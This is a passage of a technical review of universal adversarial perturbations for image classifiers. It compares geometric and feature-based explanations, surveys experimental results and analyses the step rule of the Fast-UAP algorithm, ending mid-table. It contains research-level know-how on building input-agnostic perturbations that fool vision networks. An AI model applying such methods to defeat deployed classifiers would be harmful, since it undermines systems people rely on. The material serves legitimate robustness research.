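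Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of the validation images, though they were only a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool most of them. The 2017 algorithm did about as well on the same network but required at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from a subspace built from the normals, as in the CaffeNet test, did worse. The comparison between the two subspaces is the best evidence for the curvature explanation, because both come from the same network and the perturbations have the same length.

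The researchers also checked the theorem's assumption, but less directly. Over 1,000 validation images, the average curvature in the subspace was clearly positive as long as the subspace had few dimensions. However, the theorem requires nearly every direction to reach the minimum κ, which a positive average doesn't guarantee. The theorem also divides the curvature by the length of the gradient. The researchers didn't, so their plot shows the sign of the curvature but doesn't provide a value of κ for the bound.

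The researchers also drew cross-sections of the decision boundaries of CaffeNet and LeNet in the plane spanned by r(x) and a universal perturbation v from the 2017 algorithm. The boundaries bent strongly around the images, while cross-sections along random directions were nearly flat. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it partly just shows that v works. If v fools the network on an image and is almost perpendicular to that image's normal, some boundary must lie in the direction of v.

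Many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. These networks' scores are made of flat pieces, so the curvature of the decision boundary is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the pieces join. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) explain in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that curvature measurements compare gradients at points a small distance apart, which amounts to smoothing over the joins. The measured curvature therefore describes the boundary's shape at that scale.

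### Why universal perturbations can be nearly perpendicular

The five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet had cosines of at most 0.1 with one another. They could still all exploit the same geometry, because vectors in one subspace can be nearly orthogonal. Two random vectors in a subspace of m dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√m, which is 0.1 for m = 100 and 0.05 for m = 400. Five random vectors from a subspace with a few hundred dimensions could therefore easily have no cosine above 0.1.

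Under the curved theorem, nearly all directions in the subspace work about equally well, so the vectors don't need to resemble one another. The LeNet experiment supports this, since perturbations drawn from its curved subspace also had cosines below 0.1 with one another. The 2017 algorithm can end up with any of these directions, depending on the order of its training images.

The flat model also allows diverse perturbations, but less easily. If all the normals lay along a single line, every good universal perturbation would have to point largely along that line, and any two would have a cosine near 1 or −1. The low cosines therefore rule out this simplest version of the shared-normal explanation.

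### The network classifies with the same directions

Jetley and colleagues argue that a network has shared sensitive directions because it relies on those directions to tell the classes apart.

They adapted the curvature method to one class at a time. For a class such as "frog", they moved images of other classes to their boundary with "frog", averaged the Hessians there, and took the eigenvectors of the average. They then added each eigenvector to images in increasing amounts and recorded the class scores. The most positively curved directions moved images of all kinds towards the class. One such direction for a CIFAR-10 network looks like mild diamond-shaped striping, and the network classifies a deer with this striping as a frog. Negatively curved directions moved images out of the class, and flat directions had almost no effect.

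The curves of score against amount had nearly the same shape for different images and differed mainly in height. The class score is therefore approximately a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the amount of the direction in the image and one that depends on everything else. Adding the direction then has nearly the same effect on every image, which is the property required for a universal perturbation. This would also explain why universal perturbations tend to push most images towards a few labels.

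The curves were often symmetric, so adding and subtracting the pattern both pushed images towards the same class. A flat boundary can't produce this symmetry. Jetley and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to ignore contrast, since a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the contrast never flips, don't necessarily show the symmetry.

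To test whether the directions matter for ordinary classification, the researchers kept only the parts of each image that lie along the most curved directions for each class, then measured the network's accuracy. A relatively small number of directions was often enough to determine the classification, while the flattest directions contributed little. DeepFool's perturbations and universal perturbations were concentrated in the same curved directions. When the researchers restricted DeepFool to a subspace, it found short perturbations only if that subspace was also useful for classification.

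Jetley and colleagues repeated the accuracy test with singular vectors of a matrix of DeepFool perturbations, which requires no second derivatives, and found the same pattern. The directions in which boundaries curve may therefore largely coincide with those in which the normals concentrate, so the two theorems may describe overlapping sets of directions. On LeNet, however, the curved subspace gave better universal perturbations.

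If so, removing the vulnerable directions should also reduce accuracy. The researchers discarded fine detail from ImageNet pictures by shrinking them and enlarging them again before passing them to AlexNet. Shrinking them from 227 to 100 pixels a side reduced accuracy from 57.75% to 48.1%, and DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network fooled the modified one on only 41.65% of images. Making these perturbations ten times longer raised the fooling rate to 88.3%, although their length was still only about 1.5% of the images' length.

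Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing these directions cannot make a network more robust without making it less accurate. This is convincing for a network that has already been trained, but it doesn't rule out that a different network could classify equally well using other directions.

### Does training have to produce shared directions?

For a simple kind of data, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that robust networks exist but training doesn't find them. Their inputs fall into k clusters, each with one of two labels, and the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d. The networks have two layers of weights and ReLU units, and are trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. For some such networks, changing the label of a typical input takes a perturbation of order √d.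 Once the training loss is low enough, however, gradient flow converges towards a network that classifies new inputs well but can be fooled by a much shorter perturbation. Up to its sign, this perturbation is the same for every input and every network trained this way, because it depends only on the data distribution.

A heuristic calculation shows how v can be so short. Suppose v is the sum of the k cluster centres, each multiplied by a small number a, and the network responds to each centre separately. The k responses add up to an effect of about ka, but the length of v is only about a√(kd) because the centres are nearly perpendicular. An effect of 1 needs a = 1/k, which gives a length of √(d/k). With 100 clusters, v is a tenth as long as a cluster centre. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) gives the same rate, describing such networks as vulnerable to perturbations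 of order 1/√K when there are K clusters with centres of length 1. It also conjectures that training from small initial weights leads to a more robust network if the ReLU is replaced by a modified version. If the conjecture is right, the shared vulnerability depends on the activation function as well as on the data.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, criticise the curvature theorem because its conditions refer to the closest boundary point of every image and are hard to check in practice. Their own bounds for two-label classifiers use two properties of the trained classifier that can be estimated from held-out images: the score divided by the length of its gradient, and how well the gradients align with a subspace. Suppose the top k eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the unit gradients account for a share s of the sum of its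 eigenvalues. Then the unit gradient's projection onto the subspace they span has length at least α for all but at most a share (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the images. With s = 0.8 and α = 0.5, that covers at least 73% of images.

This supports searching for perturbations in the span of the leading singular vectors, but it doesn't fully explain universal perturbations. The fooling rate in these bounds assumes that the attacker can choose a different vector from the subspace for each image, so a high rate for a subspace with a hundred dimensions doesn't show that a single vector would fool most images. Only a one-dimensional subspace corresponds to a universal perturbation, and even then the attacker may adjust the vector's length for each image.

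Dohmatob and colleagues also proved that if one label's region is bounded and the inputs are spread evenly through it, a random vector about √d times shorter than a typical input moves nearly all of them out of the region. For ImageNet, that length would be around 130. Much longer random vectors fooled few images on CaffeNet, so natural images don't fill their regions evenly.

### Tests on newer networks

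Two studies from 2026 examine the decision boundaries of more modern networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions per image. On a normally trained ResNet-50, a perturbation of length 0.5 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) along any of the first ten directions was enough to fool the network on every image. Small perturbations in many different directions can therefore push an image across a boundary, which should make it easier for one vector to fool the network on many images.

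Their curvature results fit the 2017 account less well. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, but near the images the average curvature tended to be negative for normally trained networks. This is consistent with the curved theorem, which needs positive curvature only in one shared subspace, but it means that boundaries do not generally bend round the images, even in the directions where the boundary is closest. The researchers chose these directions separately for each image and did not test whether different images share them.

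Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, because they fail on spheres, whose curvature is known. These failures are less serious than they sound. One formula's reported errors are exactly what results from counting the direction perpendicular to the surface as an extra curvature of zero. The other formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, produced far larger errors, but as printed it differs from the first only in not scaling the gradient to length 1. The 2017 analysis describes a proper projection onto the surface, which includes that scaling, so its curvature measurements are wrong only if the code followed the thesis formula literally.

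In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), Liu, Shi and colleagues prove that a minimal perturbation lies, to a first approximation, in a subspace with no more dimensions than the network has labels, which means at most 1,000 for ImageNet. But this subspace depends on the gradients at a particular image, so it can differ between images. Their measurements on ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer also treat each image separately. Their attack is more relevant here because it learns a subspace from one model's gradients on many images, then searches only within that subspace when attacking another model. This made existing black-box attacks more efficient, which suggests that the useful directions are partly shared across images.

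*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks that decode noisy radio signals. It computes a universal direction using the second-moment matrix of the gradients for individual signals. The leading eigenvector of this matrix is the first singular vector of the matrix of gradients.

Most direct tests of whether images share directions that cross their decision boundaries are old. The decay of the normals' singular values was measured on the eight-layer CaffeNet, and the 85% figure for random vectors from the curved subspace was measured on LeNet with images of 32 by 32 pixels. Jetley and colleagues tested several more architectures, but for the ImageNet networks they had to use shrunken perturbations and left out the curvature analysis. Repeating the LeNet comparison on a current ImageNet network, with vectors of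 equal length from the two subspaces, would show whether curvature still matters more than the normals.

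## Does a universal perturbation carry features of its own?

The feature explanation holds that the perturbation v contains a strong feature, a pattern that raises the scores of certain labels whatever picture it is added to, and that the picture acts as noise on that pattern. The geometric explanation instead starts from the boundaries around the pictures. The survey by Zhang and colleagues divides the existing explanations into these two kinds. The same group, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, also produced much of the evidence for the feature explanation.

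### Dominant labels

In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that universal perturbations cause most images to be classified under a few dominant labels. For GoogLeNet, they drew an arrow from label i to label j whenever most images of i were classified as j after perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within a cluster most of them pointed to a single label. The algorithm found these labels without being given them as targets, since DeepFool only searches for the nearest decision boundary. They hypothesized that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space.

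Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis on VGG-16 in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. Their perturbation fooled the network on 97.4% of the validation images, and 90.1% of all images were classified as "brain coral". If the size of the brain coral region alone explained this, random noise should often push images into it too. They added noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the labels, but only 50 of the 50,000 images were classified as brain coral, which is the 0.1% expected if all 1,000 labels were equally common.

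They also built perturbations from images of a single label. These fooled nearly as many images as before, but the dominant label changed with the label of the training images. If a label were dominant because it occupies a large region of image space, it would have stayed dominant regardless of which images were used for training.

This rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that region size is the only cause. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2017 paper never claimed this. Random noise also mostly covers directions in which the boundaries are nearly flat, so the brain coral region could still be large in the few directions that matter.

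They based their own explanation on feeding v to the network without an image. The top-scoring labels for v alone were almost exactly those that scored highest on average for the perturbed images. *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) used both geometry and data features to explain dominant labels in speech command classification.

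### Correlating the scores

The main test of the feature explanation is older. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared all 1,000 of a network's scores, where most work looks only at the highest:

1. Feed the network an image a and record its scores as a vector L_a.
2. Feed it a perturbation b alone and record L_b.
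3. Feed it the sum c = a + b and record L_c.
4. Calculate the correlation of L_c with L_a, and of L_c with L_b.

The Pearson correlation of two vectors X and Y is

r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. It equals the cosine between the two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. A value near 1 means that the same labels score high in both vectors.

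The researchers first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together, using VGG-19. In 445 pairs the sum got the same label as one of the photographs, and the higher correlation picked out the right photograph 96% of the time. They then added different perturbations to single images. *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) gives these results for a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot:

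| Added to the lorikeet | Correlation with the image alone | Correlation with the addition alone | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion |
| Per-image, untargeted | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw |
| Per-image, targeted | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion |

With a universal perturbation, the scores followed the perturbation and hardly reflected the lorikeet, whereas with a per-image perturbation they still followed the lorikeet, even though the label changed. Images of a space shuttle on ResNet-152 and a water tower on AlexNet showed the same difference. With the untargeted universal perturbation, the scores for the shuttle had a correlation of 0.76 with the perturbation and −0.04 with the image. For the water tower, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.25.

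The table also indicates how much each image and perturbation interact. Zhang and colleagues report that L_a and L_b are nearly uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with L_c add up to about the share of the variation in L_c that a weighted sum of L_a and L_b can reproduce. That share is 91% for the targeted universal perturbation and 45% for the targeted per-image one. This fits the researchers' view that a per-image perturbation forms features only in combination with its image.

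The perturbation v can be "dominant" without producing high scores. The untargeted universal perturbation cut the lorikeet image's top score from roughly 20 to roughly 5, and the network gave "Yorkshire terrier" a probability of only 6%. In this case v worked mainly by suppressing the scores the image would otherwise have had.

Feeding v alone to the network amounts to adding it to a blank picture, which weakens the test. If v sends nearly every picture to the same label, it will probably send a blank one there too, whatever the mechanism. A high correlation with v alone therefore partly reflects the fact that v is universal.

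A further experiment shows that the network's response to v alone isn't enough to make v work on real images. The researchers built a perturbation for the label "sea lion" using only white pictures. VGG-19 classified this perturbation as a sea lion when it was the whole input, but when it was added to real images, the network classified only 0.1% of them as sea lions.

If photographs act only as noise, however, it shouldn't matter much which ones the attacker uses to build v. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet training images with other collections and averaged the results over eight target labels. On VGG-16, 75.0% of images took the target label when v was built from ImageNet, 75.1% when it was built from COCO (everyday scenes), and 73.4% when it was built from Places365 (places). On VGG-19 the rate fell more, from 71.6% with ImageNet to 64.5% with Places365.

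The 2017 algorithm did much worse with substitute images, with a fooling rate of only 28.2% on GoogLeNet. The researchers conclude that an attacker doesn't need to exploit the curvature of the boundaries. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two methods also differ in their loss functions and how they update v. The boundaries around COCO photographs may well share directions with those around ImageNet photographs.

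### Why a faint pattern can outweigh a picture

A universal perturbation at the cap is about 4% of the picture's size, so the feature explanation must account for how it can dominate. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, attribute this to spatial frequency. Smooth areas of a picture are low-frequency content, while fine textures and sharp edges are high-frequency content. Natural images consist mostly of low and middle frequencies.

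The researchers extracted one frequency band from an image, set its strength, and added it to another image. They compared the network's scores for the combined image with its scores for the band and the second image separately. A stronger band had more influence on the combined scores, but frequency mattered more than strength, and higher frequencies dominated.

They found a parallel in steganography, the hiding of messages. One network hid a picture inside another picture, and a second network recovered it. The hidden signal was mostly high-frequency. The average error per pixel value in the recovered picture was 1.85 when the covering picture was a flat colour, 3.52 when it was a natural photograph, and 98.33 when it was random noise, which has plenty of high-frequency content. A photograph has relatively little high-frequency content to interfere with a hidden picture or with v.

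This may also explain which images resist universal perturbations. On VGG-16, two universal perturbations from separate runs left 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 validation images with their original labels, and 1,028 images were in both groups. If the groups were independent, they would share about 34 images. In a preliminary check, Zhang and colleagues found that resistant images tended to have more edges and repetitive patterns. One example is an image of a pineapple that was still classified as a pineapple under a targeted perturbation, with a correlation of 0.85 with the image and 0.28 with the perturbation.

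Resistance also varies by label. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an attack that fooled VGG-16 on 46% of images on average, with rates below 20% for 77 labels and above 80% for 37.

Zhang and colleagues describe universal perturbations that attack most images as strictly high-frequency, unlike per-image ones. When they restricted v to high frequencies, the fooling rate fell by only 0.3 points on VGG-16 and by 8.3 on ResNet-152. So v remains largely effective without low frequencies, but this doesn't rule out that low frequencies could also work.

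The pattern's structure must matter as well as its high frequency, because random noise also has high frequency but fools networks on far fewer images. In the data-free study, adding a checkerboard reduced the average accuracy of eight networks to 25.3%, compared with 67.3% for random noise. Both perturbations had a maximum norm about two and a half times the usual cap.

### Neural collapse

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, connect universal perturbations to neural collapse, which happens late in training. Let h be the vector of features that a network computes for an image just before its final layer turns them into scores, and let μ_c be the average of these vectors over images with label c. One part of neural collapse is that the spread within each label shrinks towards zero:

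Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ → 0

All images of dogs, for instance, end up with nearly the same features. Ye and colleagues argue that one perturbation can work on so many images because of this loss of variety. Their method, FG-UAP, adjusts v to minimize the cosine between the features of x and x + v. It fooled six convolutional networks on 91.5% to 98.5% of images.

The perturbed images gathered around a common feature direction. The most common label covered 93% of them on VGG-16, 86% on ResNet-152 and 64% to 79% on three vision transformers. On all nine networks, the most common label was also the one the network gave to the perturbation v alone. On AlexNet, v fooled 97.8% of the images but the most common label covered only 35%, so a perturbation can be universal without having a single dominant label.

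*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) still explains FG-UAP through neural collapse, arguing that the convergence of features to class means allows a single common perturbation. But collapse brings together images that share a label, while the averages for different labels must stay apart for the network to classify at all. Collapse could therefore explain why one perturbation works on all dogs, but not why the same one works on teapots. It also describes the features of unperturbed images, and two images with the same features needn't respond to v in the same way.

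The results of Ye and colleagues point to something shared across labels. Using one training image per label instead of fifty lowered the fooling rate by less than a percentage point, which fits their argument. But perturbations built from only 32 images, randomly rotated and flipped for variety, fooled 88% to 97% of images, even though at least 968 of the 1,000 labels had no image in that set.

### Visible patterns and useful information

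Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined what targeted perturbations contain, using a ResNet-18 network and a version of ImageNet with ten broad labels, such as bird, feline and truck. When magnified, the universal perturbations showed recognisable parts of their target, such as birds or the outlines of cars. The researchers cut random 80-by-80-pixel patches from each perturbation and tested them separately. The patches that looked most like the target also made the network assign the target's label to the most images. Per-image perturbations had no recognisable regions of this kind.

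Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted them sideways or up and down, but the effect of per-image perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% after a shift of more than eight pixels.

The next experiment measured how much a new network could learn about the labels from the perturbations. For each training image, the researchers chose a random label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and relabelled the image to match, so that only the perturbation was connected with the new label. They trained a fresh ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on ordinary ones. Its accuracy was 74.5% after training with per-image perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones.

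They then varied the number of images used to build each perturbation:

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The recognisable shapes became obvious only at around 64 images, when most of the useful information had already gone. A perturbation can therefore look like a bird to a person without helping a network much to recognise birds. A lack of variety may explain part of this, since a network can learn to detect a few recurring patterns without learning much else about birds.

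This complicates Jetley and colleagues' argument that networks classify with the same directions that make them vulnerable. An accuracy of 23.2% is above chance, so universal perturbations use some information that helps with ordinary images, but they seem to use only a small part of it.

### How to separate the two explanations

For a linear classifier, the two explanations are the same. Its scores for a picture x are Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector, so adding v to any picture changes the scores by Wv. This change is the classifier's response to the pattern v, and it also determines how far v moves a picture towards each boundary, because the boundaries' normals are differences between the rows of W.

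For deep networks, the feature and geometric explanations still overlap. Both predict that v works on new images, and a strong shared feature would make the boundaries around different images face or bend in related directions. In its broadest sense, the geometric explanation can't be wrong, because any change of label crosses a boundary. But predictions from local geometry, meaning the distance, normal and curvature at the nearest boundary point, can fail.

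A recent test supports the feature explanation but doesn't distinguish it from the geometric one. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) measured the entropy of each layer's activity, which is low when a few units dominate. On a ResNet-50, perturbed and clean images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers the perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of v alone. The data-free study had found a similar shift on VGG-16, where the features of x + v resembled those of x in the first few layers and those of v in most later ones.

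Sun and colleagues then retrained seven networks on images altered to have low entropy, without using any universal perturbations. The average success rate of targeted attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. This suggests that dominance by a few features matters, but retraining also moves the decision boundaries, so the change in geometry could explain the drop.

If −v works as well as v, that doesn't settle whether v carries features of its own. The curvature theorem predicts this symmetry, but features could also produce it. A pattern and its negative needn't have the same effect, but Jetley and colleagues found that networks often respond to both in the same way. Shifting v isn't decisive either. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere in a picture, so the shared subspace of boundary directions may include shifted copies of v.

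A better experiment would draw random vectors of equal length from the subspace in which the boundaries curve most, without aiming at any label. The network's scores for each vector alone would predict its dominant label. If the vectors fooled the network on most images but it assigned those images many different labels unrelated to the prediction, curvature would be enough to fool it without a dominant feature. If it mostly assigned the predicted labels, the directions of high curvature would be carrying features.

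Researchers could also test the feature explanation by matching images on their distance to the nearest boundary and its curvature there, then comparing how often images with and without repetitive textures resist the perturbation. If the textured images still resisted more often, the feature explanation would predict a difference that local geometry could not explain.

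## How does Fast-UAP use the orientation of perturbation vectors?

Fast-UAP keeps the loop of the 2017 algorithm but changes how it chooses each step. When the perturbation v fails to fool the classifier on a picture, the 2017 algorithm adds the shortest step that changes the label, whatever its direction. Fast-UAP instead looks for a step that changes the label and points in nearly the same direction as v. Because of how vectors add, Dai and Shu expect this to make v grow faster, so that it needs fewer pictures and less time. However, the rule they write down doesn't determine which step to add.

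### Why the sum can grow slowly

The squared length of a vector is its dot product with itself. For v plus a step Δv, this gives

‖v + Δv‖² = (v + Δv) · (v + Δv) = ‖v‖² + ‖Δv‖² + 2 v · Δv

By the definition of the cosine, v · Δv equals ‖v‖ ‖Δv‖ cos(v, Δv), which gives the length formula used earlier. Only the last term of that formula depends on direction, so for fixed lengths, v + Δv is longest when the two vectors point the same way and shortest when they point in opposite directions.

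Suppose the perturbation v = (3, 0) fails to change the classifier's label for an image x, and there are two rival labels, each with a flat boundary. From x + v, the shortest step to the first boundary is (−1, 2), and the shortest step to the second is (2, 1.5).

| Step | Length of step | Cosine with v | v + step | Length of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 2.24 | −0.45 | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| (2, 1.5) | 2.50 | 0.80 | (5, 1.5) | 5.22 |

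The 2017 algorithm takes the first step because it is shorter, and this reduces the length of v from 3 to 2.83. The second step is only 12% longer but would lengthen v to 5.22. Nearly all of the difference comes from orientation, since a step of length 2.5 with the first step's cosine would bring the length of v to only 2.92.

In practice v soon becomes much longer than the individual steps. If v has reached a length of 1,000, adding a step of length 95, which is typical for GoogLeNet, has these effects:

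| Cosine between v and the step | New length of v | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,095 | +95 |
| 0.5 | 1,051 | +51 |
| 0.1 | 1,014 | +14 |
| 0 | 1,004.5 | +4.5 |
| −0.1 | 995 | −5 |
| −0.5 | 956 | −44 |

A slightly negative cosine is therefore enough to make v shorter.

Dai and Shu argue that this happens often because minimal perturbations have arbitrary orientations. In their illustration with three images, v is shorter after the second step than after the first, and the final v is too short to push all three images across their boundaries.

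Calling the orientations of the perturbation vectors "arbitrary" is too strong, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the normals to CaffeNet's decision boundaries concentrate in relatively few directions. But their singular values don't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so steps along the same line can still cancel. The 2017 algorithm also skips pictures that the current perturbation v already fools. If the boundaries are flat, these tend to be pictures whose boundaries v points towards, so the remaining pictures are more likely to need steps that point elsewhere or backwards. This selection supports the view that steps partly cancel, even if the normals of all pictures are related.

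The drawing shows each perturbation starting from the original picture, but both algorithms compute the step from x + v. Such a step changes that picture's label even when it makes v shorter, at least until the cap trims the sum. In the earlier example with three pictures, v shrank from 5 to 4.12 at the step that made it fool picture 2, so a shorter v does not always mean lost progress. Recording the length of v and the cosine of every step during a run would show how often the steps pull v back, but Dai and Shu report neither.

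### The algorithm line by line

Fast-UAP takes a set of pictures X, a classifier k and a target fooling rate τ. It then runs as follows:

1. Set v = 0.
2. Shuffle X.
3. Take the next picture x. If the classifier already gives x + v a different label from x, go on to the next picture.
4. If v is still zero, compute the minimal perturbation of x and call it Δv.
5. Otherwise, look for the step Δv with the largest cosine to v among all steps that change the label.
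6. Replace v with v + Δv, and clip every entry to between −10 and 10.
7. After the last picture, measure the fooling rate. If it is below τ, return to line 2.

Line 4 is needed because the cosine with a zero vector is undefined. It applies only to the first picture, which is random because of the shuffle. That picture's minimal perturbation sets the reference direction for the second step, the sum of the first two perturbations sets it for the third, and so on, so the direction can change as the algorithm runs.

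Line 5 contains the new idea. In symbols, the step is

Δv = arg max over u of cos(u, v), subject to k(x + v + u) ≠ k(x)

where "arg max" means the u that gives the largest value. The 2017 algorithm has the same condition but minimises ‖u‖₂.

The clipping in line 6 is the same operation as the 2017 algorithm's projection under the maximum norm, so it can change the direction of v and undo some of the alignment. The picture can also keep its original label, because clipping may remove a part of the step that was needed to change it.

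Dai and Shu don't fully explain when the algorithm stops. They say that it checks the fooling rate after every pass over the training set, but they define the rate over "testing samples", so it is unclear which pictures are used for the check. They also report reaching some targets with far fewer pictures than the 10,000 in their training set. The algorithm as written checks the rate only after a full pass, so for those results they must have used smaller sets or checked partway through. To find the highest rate that each method could reach, they set τ to 100% and stopped when the rate no longer rose, but they don't specify how many passes without improvement they allowed before stopping.

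### Why the cap applies to every pixel

Dai and Shu dropped the Euclidean cap because it doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. A perturbation with the maximum length of 2,000 could change 100 of the 150,528 pixel values by 200 each and leave the rest unchanged. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, so those changes would be obvious.

Dai and Shu's evidence is a picture perturbed in two ways, once for DenseNet-121 and once for ResNet-50. Fast-UAP made both perturbations under a Euclidean cap, and both cause visible colour shifts near the edges. The method itself may make these shifts worse. Steps that point the same way as v tend to add to the entries that are already large, and projection under a Euclidean cap shrinks all entries in the same proportion, so it doesn't even them out. Dai and Shu don't show the same picture with a perturbation from the 2017 algorithm, which would test whether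 Fast-UAP makes the shifts worse.

The choice of cap also affects the original argument, because the formula for the length of a sum uses Euclidean length, while the cap limits the size of each entry. Once some entries reach 10 or −10, v can grow only through the others. A step that points exactly along v would lengthen it by the step's full length without clipping, but may add much less after clipping.

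### What happens if the rule is taken literally

The rule in line 5 puts no limit on the length of the step, and this causes two different problems.

The first arises when making v longer is enough to change the label. In the two-rival example, v = (3, 0) and the second boundary lies 2.5 away from x + v in the direction (0.8, 0.6). A step (t, 0) covers 0.8t of that distance, so it reaches the boundary at t = 3.125. The step (3.2, 0) therefore changes the label, and its cosine with v is 1, higher than the 0.8 of (2, 1.5). But (4, 0) and (400, 0) also change the label with a cosine of 1, so the rule ranks them equally with (3.2, 0).

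With 1,000 labels, this would be the usual case. In a linear classifier, adding more of v raises one label's score faster than any other, barring ties, so every picture eventually gets that label. Only pictures that already had it keep their original label. ReLU networks typically behave the same way when v is extremely long, because v then outweighs both the picture and the network's fixed offsets.

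If the program always chose a multiple of v, v would remain a scaled copy of the first picture's minimal perturbation, and only clipping could change its direction. After a long enough step, clipping would set every non-zero entry to 10 or −10. Adding another multiple of v and clipping again would then produce the same vector, so the algorithm would be stuck.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two perturbations on CaffeNet that resemble this result. One was a DeepFool perturbation for a single random picture, scaled to different lengths. The other came from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value up or down by the same amount to fool the network on one picture. At a Euclidean norm of 2,000, both fooled far fewer pictures than the universal perturbation did. Dai and Shu's perturbations fooled more than 80% of new pictures on each of the seven networks they attacked.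 The comparison is indirect because the networks and the cap differ, but the gap is so large that Dai and Shu's program is very unlikely to solve the problem exactly as written.

The paper's text suggests a partial fix, since it describes the extra perturbation as sending the image to the decision boundary, whereas the formula allows any distance beyond it. If the step has to stop at the boundary, the example has a single best answer, (3.125, 0). However, the direction of v still doesn't change, and the steps can be very long. For a flat boundary at distance d whose normal has a positive cosine c with v, a step along v has to be d/c long to reach the boundary. With d = 95 and c = 0.1, the step is 950 long, ten times the minimal perturbation.

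The second problem arises when v points away from the boundary. Suppose the example has only the first rival, so that the shortest step is (−1, 2). A step (u₁, u₂) reaches the boundary when −u₁ + 2u₂ = 5. All of the steps in this table do so:

| Step | Length of step | Cosine with v | v + step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 2.24 | −0.45 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.60 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
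| (15, 10) | 18.03 | 0.83 | (18, 10) | (10, 10) |
| (95, 50) | 107.35 | 0.88 | (98, 50) | (10, 10) |

Longer steps have larger cosines, which approach 0.894 but never reach it, so the problem has no solution. The limit is the cosine for the direction (2, 1), which is parallel to the boundary, so a step in that direction never reaches the boundary. For any flat boundary that faces away from v, the limit is √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between v and the direction straight to the boundary. Making the step stop at the boundary doesn't help, because every step in the table already ends there.

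Limiting the step's length would solve this. If steps could be at most 5 long, the best one in the example would be (3, 4). But Dai and Shu mention no such limit, and a program would still have to search 150,528 dimensions for the best direction.

### A version that could work

Dai and Shu's preprint gives no procedure for solving the problem in line 5. The likeliest one is a small change to DeepFool, which already computes a step towards each rival label's boundary and takes the shortest. A program could take the one with the largest cosine to v instead. This is a reconstruction, and Dai and Shu do not state it as their rule. It would work as follows:

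1. Start from x + v and compute DeepFool's candidate step rⱼ for each rival label j.
2. Take the candidate with the largest cosine to v.
3. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new point. Once it has, lengthen the total step slightly, as DeepFool does.

In the example, the candidates are (−1, 2) and (2, 1.5). DeepFool selects the first, and this version selects the second. Both methods select from a finite set of candidates, so there is always an answer, and it is unique unless two candidates tie.

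Three details of Dai and Shu's account fit this reconstruction. First, they write that the chosen perturbation "is not always the minimal one", which makes sense if the nearest boundary sometimes also has the best cosine, whereas the literal rule would almost never choose the minimal perturbation. Second, they describe the step as ending at the boundary. Third, their drawing shows steps that point in similar directions to v but are not parallel to it. These details do not prove that their program works this way, and other rules could fit equally well.

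In the earlier hand calculation, each of the three pictures had one flat boundary, and the 2017 algorithm never fooled all three. To see what the change could achieve, suppose picture 2 has a second rival, whose boundary is 8 away in the direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Picture | Candidate steps | Cosine with v | Step added | New v | Length of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | none, since v = 0 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 5.00 |
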